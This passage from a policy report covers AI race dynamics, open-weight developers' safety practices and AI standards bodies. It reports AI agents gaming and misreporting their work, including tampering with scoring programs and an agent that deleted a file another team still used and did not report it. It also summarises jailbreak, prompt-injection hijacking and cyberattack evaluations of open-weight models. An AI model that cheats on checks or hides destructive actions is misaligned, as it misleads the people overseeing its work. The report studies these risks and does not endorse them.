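For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, making pacing easier to sustain. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about harm to other people.

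Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that learn about a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival finds out and responds. When danger is in the middle range and the hazard stays below a certain ceiling, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

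Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was harmful in their model because teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival stops cooperating, so knowing what rivals are doing helps them restrain each other. AI companies are closer to the second case because they release new systems every few months. But the most important information in Fudenberg and Koh's model is about systems that a developer hasn't released, so test results like those METR obtained from Anthropic would help more with pacing than another set of published weights.

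What one cautious developer can achieve alone is less clear. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving more carefully. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to their other potential gains. In Gan's main example, if one lab holds back a little, the others don't respond, and if it holds back a lot, they slow down only partly.

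The models differ most in whether competitors can react to each other and in how much a small lead is worth.

| Model | Important assumptions | When the risk rises | What it implies about openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score always wins; teams choose safety once | More teams, narrower leads or more enmity, in most cases | Harmful if it narrows leads, helpful if it lowers enmity |
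| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two competitors; luck matters; the loser's AI can also do harm | Small leads decide the race | Knowing rivals' capabilities often helps unless the race is highly decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states that can wait and learn | A capable state trails a bitter enemy | Helping that state catch up can lower the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety | More firms share the same resources | No direct result |
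| Gan | Each lab has its own computing power; safety effort is fixed | More labs, or a larger reward for being early | Complete and immediate publication removes the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms that can respond to each other | Slow safety progress or hidden capabilities | Transparency about capabilities makes restraint easier |

Three of the six models have only two competitors, so they cannot show whether pacing would last among the dozen or so serious developers that exist today. More developers would presumably make pacing harder, because each has more rivals to watch and any one of them can abandon it.

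### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people act in a race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against another company. In every round, a Safe choice moved the player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

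A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all the money earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the summary statistics and the main analysis agree on this one.)

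The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

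The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and about a fifth lower in the other (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when ahead. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these findings are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

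The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but very little to the idea that falling behind causes it. Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether adding developers makes people less careful. Unlike in most of the models, an unsafe player risked only their own earnings. Someone whose choices could hurt everyone might be more careful, or less careful if others shared the losses.

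### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety policies let them change their requirements if a rival is less careful. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

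Each company could defend its provision by arguing that its model's marginal risk is lower once a careless developer has released the same capability. But if several companies reason this way, one careless developer can lead all of them to lower their standards. The more developers there are at the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one is careless. An open-weight release could also have a more lasting effect than a closed one, since nobody can withdraw the model later.

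These provisions show that companies expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but not that it has made any of them less safe. To find that out, outsiders would need to see how a company's split of computing power between safety and capabilities changes when a rival gets closer. METR's assessment would have included only a single check of that split, and Anthropic dropped it.

Company leaders say they would prefer a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. A slowdown could both help safety and protect profits, since a rule that slows everyone also makes it harder for a newcomer to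 overtake the leading companies.

### Is it really a race?

Some critics think talk of a race exaggerates the competition and helps to create it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread belief in the United States that the country is already racing China to AGI. In 2024 a commission created by the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could provoke such a race by acting as if China were.

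The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of misjudging a rival. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the US government continued, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war. Better information might have removed the original reason to hurry without slowing the project.

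If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, openness could help by showing Americans what Chinese developers can and cannot do. But openness would not end competition among American companies, which have strong commercial reasons to be first whatever China does. Gan's three racing labs, for example, are all in one country. The criticism therefore applies more to politicians who invoke China to oppose safety rules than to the claim that companies feel pressure to hurry.

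In the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher accepts that there is a race but rejects the common description of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm prefers to slow down as long as it expects the other to do the same, so the firms need good reasons to trust each other but don't have to overcome a temptation to cheat. Gan's labs are much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by speeding up if the others kept to the common pace.

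Rivalry might even make the world safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts on AI and security, considers whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the period before AGI when governments are unsure who is ahead. Contributor Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. If uncertainty is the main danger, getting through that period quickly is appealing.

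But a faster race could add to the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. With rapid progress, such estimates would go out of date sooner. There would also be less time for safety research, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow safety progress makes it harder for rivals to hold back.

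## Do open-weight developers adopt each other's safety practices?

Developers who publish what they build could copy each other's precautions, though competition may also tempt them to cut safety work. They already copy each other's engineering. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5 with a technique for processing long texts with less computation, which DeepSeek had published a few months earlier. Safety practices have spread more slowly. Unlike a faster method, a borrowed safety test adds expense without improving the product, and it may give the developer a reason to delay its release.

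### What developers report

Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations whose open-weight models people download most, then read the technical report or model card for each one's most popular recent model as of October 2025. They looked for five measures: curating training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing the model in stages, and making copies traceable. Six of the ten reports mentioned curating data, sometimes in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI's covered tests of tampered versions, and no report mentioned any of the other three measures.

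All five American developers mentioned curating data, but only one of the four Chinese developers did. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may do more than it reports. Describing a measure also doesn't prove that it worked.

The table combines some of their results with later releases and with Meta's Llama 4, which Özcan and colleagues examined.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported |
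|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | None of the five measures |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | No public assessment against Meta's own safety framework |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | A few sentences on curating data |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (2025) | None of the five measures |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Data curation; tests of versions modified for misuse |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | No test results for its safeguards |
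| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Two weeks of testing with security partners before releasing the weights |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Removal of hacking data, with a test of its effect |

Developers' written safety frameworks vary just as much. Meta's did not commit the company to publishing its assessments, according to Özcan and colleagues. In July 2025, Mistral's covered only moderation of users' inputs, not tests for dangerous capabilities. In its February 2025 framework, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. For an open-weight model such as Ergo, that promise is useful only if the safeguards still work after someone modifies the model.

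Staged release may be spreading. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It had left a similar gap in July with the previous model, Kimi K3, and the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment four days before the weights were due. Such a gap helps outside testers whatever the developer's reason for it. But until the weights are out, only the developer can sell access to the model, so the gap does not prove that Moonshot was copying a safety practice.

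Alibaba in China and IBM and Nvidia in the United States have also published filter models, which screen requests or answers. These filters are optional, but they can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users from misusing a model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing the model in August 2025. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then compared the modified versions with other open-weight and closed models.

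The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss assumed that an attacker had already removed the safeguards, which makes it much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI could also have cancelled the release if the results had been alarming. But attackers may later have better training methods or tools than OpenAI had in 2025, and they will still have the weights. OpenAI also chose the tests and decided what counted as an acceptable result. Its conclusion rested partly on a comparison with other models of the time, so it did not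 establish that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at finding and exploiting security flaws with more training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced this to security-related texts in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material from both stages but kept general coding tasks.

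To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to take control by running code it chose. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

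The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had scored only 33%. Without the removal, the new training would have raised that score by 57.5 percentage points. The removal reversed about a sixth of that gain, so the public still received a model that is much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

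Moonshot's experiment is still valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure. It suggests that a model can learn most of its hacking ability from ordinary programming, which would explain why filtering works poorly in this field. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because the test and the unfiltered version are internal to Moonshot. The published scores also don't show how easily an attacker could restore the lost ability. Moonshot could use OpenAI's method to investigate this by fine-tuning both versions on the same hacking material and measuring how quickly the difference disappears.

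Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. It justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI reasoned about gpt-oss in a similar way. An open-weight model that meets this standard can still be more useful to a criminal than a slightly more capable closed model, because closed models come with filters and account monitoring. The standard also sets no upper limit on ability. If closed developers release stronger models sooner, open-weight developers can follow a few months later and still meet it.

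### Independent measurements

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found that its safeguards depended heavily on how someone phrased a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests CAISI wrote asking for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on a browser component, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. This could explain why SaferAI, whose tests also used practical tasks, recorded no refusals.

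GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also did not remove the safeguards built into the model's weights, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

The model did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. None of the 31 publicly available attacks CAISI tried worked. When CAISI used software that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

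Two weeks later, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole 32-step network attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results for a wider range of developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 sets of tests and keeps the questions private so they stay out of training data. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team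 was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But two closed models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

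### Openness, country or company?

CAISI's comparison of safeguards cannot separate the effect of openness from that of country, because its American models were closed and its Chinese models had open weights. Gray Swan's results help a little, because they show that neither factor fully explains poor performance. The model from Nvidia, an American company, ranked near the bottom with the two Chinese models, and the two worst models were closed.

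The company seems to matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic took all the top places. But Google's closed models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so models from the same company can behave very differently. Open-weight models more likely did poorly because their developers spend less on this part of training, or started working on it later, since publishing weights does not make an agent cheat. Twenty models are too few to test this properly.

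Z.ai's history also suggests that a developer's safety practices depend on more than its country and whether it publishes open weights. In 2025, its report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures that Casper and colleagues looked for. A year later, Z.ai was still a Chinese open-weight developer, but it let security partners test GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. Two likely causes of the change are the model's greater hacking ability and more attention from governments and competitors, neither of which requires Z.ai to have copied another open-weight developer.

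### Who pays for safeguards on a free model?

The developer of an open-weight model pays for its safeguards, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Casper and colleagues think companies have only limited incentives to develop strong safeguards, partly because every safeguard will fail against a determined enough attacker. A safeguard can also make the product worse. For instance, when Moonshot removed hacking data, it made its model less useful to people who look for flaws to fix.

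Some open-weight developers also have less money than their technical success suggests. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Once the weights are public, other companies can sell access to the same model without paying for its training or safety tests. A licence can limit this, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive one.

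Developers have a stronger incentive to adopt a safety practice when their customers want the protection it provides. A company that lets an agent read its email does not want strangers to hijack it, so a developer can sell resistance to hijacking. Refusing to help with a cyberattack mostly protects other people. This may be why GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well but readily built attacks. Customer demand is not always enough, though. Customers also do not want agents that cheat, yet open-weight models did badly on Gray Swan's test.

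The law does not yet make up for these weak incentives. Tse and colleagues write that it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This rule is fair to the original developer, but it gives a victim little help if the person who modified the model is anonymous or lives abroad.

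Outside researchers could do some of the safety testing for free, but some major open-weight developers do not promise to refrain from legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith. A few create legal or technical barriers to such testing, according to Casper and colleagues.

Public criticism can also push developers towards caution. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But an open-weight developer that wants foreign customers and fears a ban has good reason to answer such warnings, for example by publishing a safety test.

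A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping its best model closed. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Closing a model can serve both profit and safety, because the developer earns money from every user and can still act against misuse. If the most careful open-weight developers did this, the remaining open models would come from less careful ones, and outside researchers would lose access to some of the strongest models.

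### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The clearest attempt to give open-weight developers shared safety practices is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026. It adapts a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which developers manage moderately dangerous models by checking users' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use. None of these measures work once people can run the weights themselves, so the new framework has developers do most of their risk management before release.

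It has six stages:

1. Identify how people could misuse the model and what could go wrong by accident.
2. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk and for early warnings.
3. Analyse the model, including versions that someone has modified for harm, and compare it with what is already available.
4. Place it in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk, for example by filtering training data.
6. Assign responsibility for all of this within the company and among those who host or adapt the model.

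Developers can publish the weights of a green model. They should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one.

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds the harm society can absorb. Better defences could therefore make acceptable a model that would have been too dangerous a year earlier. Tse and colleagues also say that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one, and that developers should regularly review the combined effect of successive releases. This is stricter than Moonshot's rule of staying behind the most capable closed models.

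The framework relies on overall judgement to combine these four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. But a developer can withdraw a misaligned model only if the weights are not public, even though releasing them does not cause the misalignment.

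Z.ai is the only model developer among the framework's authors, and its recommendations are not binding. The framework uses the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example but does not report what a modified version of that model could do. It does reflect an international exchange of ideas, since it cites OpenAI's worst-case experiment and British and European guidance, and its authors discussed open-weight risks with others at workshops in Paris and Shanghai.

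Tse and colleagues also say that testing a model after hostile fine-tuning is necessary before open release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has thus endorsed a test that only OpenAI had reported among the ten developers Casper and colleagues compared. If Z.ai reports such a test for its next open-weight model, that will be much better evidence that a safety practice has spread from one developer to a rival in another country.

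## Can standards bodies and safety institutes set common rules across borders?

Z.ai can drop the tests it endorsed whenever it likes, and its competitors never agreed to them. International standards bodies exist partly to solve this problem. They turn good practice at a few companies into a written requirement that buyers and governments in many countries can use. Governments have also created AI safety institutes and commissioned joint scientific reports, which could supply the tests and evidence for such a requirement.

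### How a standard gains force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies, one per country. According to ISO, each body chooses whether to join a committee as a participating member, which votes, or as an observing member, which can only follow the work and comment. The experts who write the text come from industry, consumer groups, universities, charities and government, according to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*. They work by consensus, meaning that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial point, even if some members would have preferred a different text. National members then have three months to vote on the draft. Under ISO's published rules, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

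ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. China and the United States both belong to it, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018, with an American chair and secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members, and more than a third of the national bodies come from developing countries. If all 49 participating members vote, a draft needs 33 votes to pass, so neither China nor the United States can pass or block one alone. A country with no frontier developer has the same vote as either of them, though it may not be able to afford to send experts to years of meetings.

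Standards are voluntary. Companies usually adopt one because a customer's contract requires it or a law refers to it. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A standard can therefore spread to rival countries without a treaty.

### What does ISO/IEC 42001 certify?

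The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a set of policies and procedures for managing AI. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor that it assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

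The certificate does not mean that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how much help a model may give a hacker, for example, and a company could accept large risks while faithfully following its own procedures. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on an organisation's processes with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems and product safety. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and sixteen months later METR judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The auditor and METR could both be right, because the auditor assessed the company's processes and METR assessed the report's reasoning.

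Certifying a process still has some value. A company that records its decisions gives investigators something to examine after an accident, and a buyer in Nairobi can ask a Chinese and an American supplier for the same certificate. Certification is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer's certificate does not cover someone who downloads and retrains the model.

The committee has started work that deals more directly with AI models. Its 61 active projects include a series on testing AI systems and others on incident reporting and the risks of generative AI. But in one group's plans, testing systems that keep learning after release is at least five years away. Another group lists a "potential AGI related topic" for the same period.

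### The European standards

The European Union can give a standard much more force. The European Commission asks two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that match the requirements of a law. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements.

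This arrangement makes the law depend on standards arriving on time, and they were late. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, the two bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if national members supported it at the consultation stage. Comments from that stage would be considered only for the standard's next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described this as exceptional and temporary.

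The first standard, EN 18286, followed in July 2026, and it too concerns management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still unfinished then.

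By then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Late standards were only one reason for the delay. The regulation also cites late guidance and governments that were slow to set up national authorities.

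Even a complete set of these standards would not cover most of the dangers that worry critics of open weights. The standards apply to high-risk uses, while a different part of the Act covers the risk that a general-purpose model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Commission had not requested any standards for that part by October 2026. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

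### One standard or several?

European standards work has also moved away from international work. In 2024 the responsible European committee, JTC 21, declined to develop two important standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributed the decision to the "specificities of the European context".

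There was a substantive reason to separate. An organisation can use a management standard to control risks to itself, such as lawsuits, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The draft European standard on risk management explicitly excludes risks faced by the organisation, according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards body DIN. But the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

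The split is only partial. SC 42, JTC 21 and an IEC committee planned a joint ballot on technical specifications for AI in safety-critical equipment, where engineers share a long tradition of measuring failures. Standards bodies seem to agree more easily on how often a machine fails than on whose rights a system may affect.

People can download a trillion-parameter AI model but can't find out who argued for what in JTC 21, the committee that writes European standards for AI. A complainant told the European Ombudsman that the public cannot read the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplies most of the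 participants in standard-setting, and described this as partly a functional feature of such technical work. The Commission pays for some experts from universities, small companies and civil society to attend.

### Can standards keep up with models?

JTC 21 began its risk-management standard in April 2024, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives an expected publication date of 30 March 2027, almost three years later. The table lists the European work alongside some of the models released in the meantime.

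| Date | European standards | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First deadline passes | Meta releases Llama 4 |
| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | OpenAI releases gpt-oss |
| May and June 2026 | Risk-management draft goes out for comment | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which stalls partway through a simulated 32-step attack |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality-management standard | Kimi K3 completes the same attack once in ten attempts |
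| October 2026 | That standard gains legal effect | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The slow pace matters less for some standards than for others. A rule that companies must assess risks before release stays current when a better model appears, but a rule that a model must fail a particular hacking test could be obsolete before members vote on it. This helps explain why standards bodies write so much about management, but it also means that the longest-lasting standards specify the least about a model's behaviour.

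One way around this is a slow-changing standard that could require developers to run the current version of a named test suite, which safety institutes would update every few months. Someone would have to decide who is in charge of the tests. An unnamed group of experts who met in December 2024 asked for this to be settled for open-source AI, in a statement published by the Center for Data Innovation. They also wanted countries without a safety institute to be included in the discussions.

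### Why cryptography did better

Cryptography is the strongest evidence that people in many countries can agree on a technical safety standard. A large enough quantum computer would break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. In 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, invited researchers anywhere in the world to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals from 25 countries and published the complete ones. Researchers then spent years trying to break one another's designs.

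Some of the breaks came late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM Research in Zurich, showed that an ordinary laptop could defeat one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke a version of SIKE, which NIST had just advanced to a further round, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had survived years of review, but few people relied on either yet, so the process had worked. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, and the one for exchanging encryption keys, ML-KEM, came from a team working mostly in Europe.

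Researchers kept checking the mathematics behind ML-KEM despite political rivalry. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the lattice problems on which ML-KEM relies. Other researchers found an error within about a week, and Chen acknowledged that the algorithm did not work.

A harder test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results that an internal Claude model had found, with computer-checked proofs. The Record reported that three of them support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings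 on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the matching standard for digital signatures, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. By 3 December NIST had also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

Experts could respond within days largely because they already agreed on what a break is. For a method like ML-KEM, imagine an attacker who sees an encrypted key, together with either the real key or a random one, and has to say which it is. The attacker may also ask for the decryption of any other message. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so cryptographers measure

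advantage = | probability of a correct answer − 1/2 |

A break is a method that gains a meaningful advantage with less computation than the level specified in the standard. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, that level is the computation needed to find a 128-bit key for AES, a widely used cipher, by searching through 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Anyone can check a claimed attack against this definition without trusting the person who claims it.

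Nobody has an equivalent definition for a dangerous AI model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the practical ones, so reasonable people could disagree about whether its safeguards had failed. A cipher is also short enough to specify completely and can stay in use for decades, while developers can't specify a model's behaviour in advance and often replace the model within months.

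The incentives differ too. Competing companies want a common encryption standard because two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same method, but a chatbot in Shenzhen works just as well if one in San Francisco has different safeguards. Breaking a proposed cipher earns a researcher credit and harms nobody, whereas publishing a way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards also helps attackers.

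Parts of AI safety could still borrow the method. A developer could filter a harmless subject out of a model's training data, publish the weights, and challenge anyone to restore the knowledge for less than a stated cost. The challenge would roughly define what counts as breaking tamper resistance, and outsiders could attempt it in public without learning anything dangerous. It would not settle how much a model can safely know about biology or hacking.

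Cryptographers have not fully overcome national suspicion, either. NIST once standardised a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that very probably contained a backdoor from the US National Security Agency, and ISO adopted it too. NIST withdrew it in 2014. China began its own search for post-quantum algorithms in 2025 instead of accepting NIST's. The Record also reported that, in the week Anthropic's papers came out, US officials urged a faster switch to the new standards because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. Outside researchers cannot check those discoveries.

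### The network of safety institutes

Safety institutes can act faster than standards bodies because they don't need 33 countries to approve a test. Several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which now produces most of the leading open-weight models, was not among them. In February 2025 it set up a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

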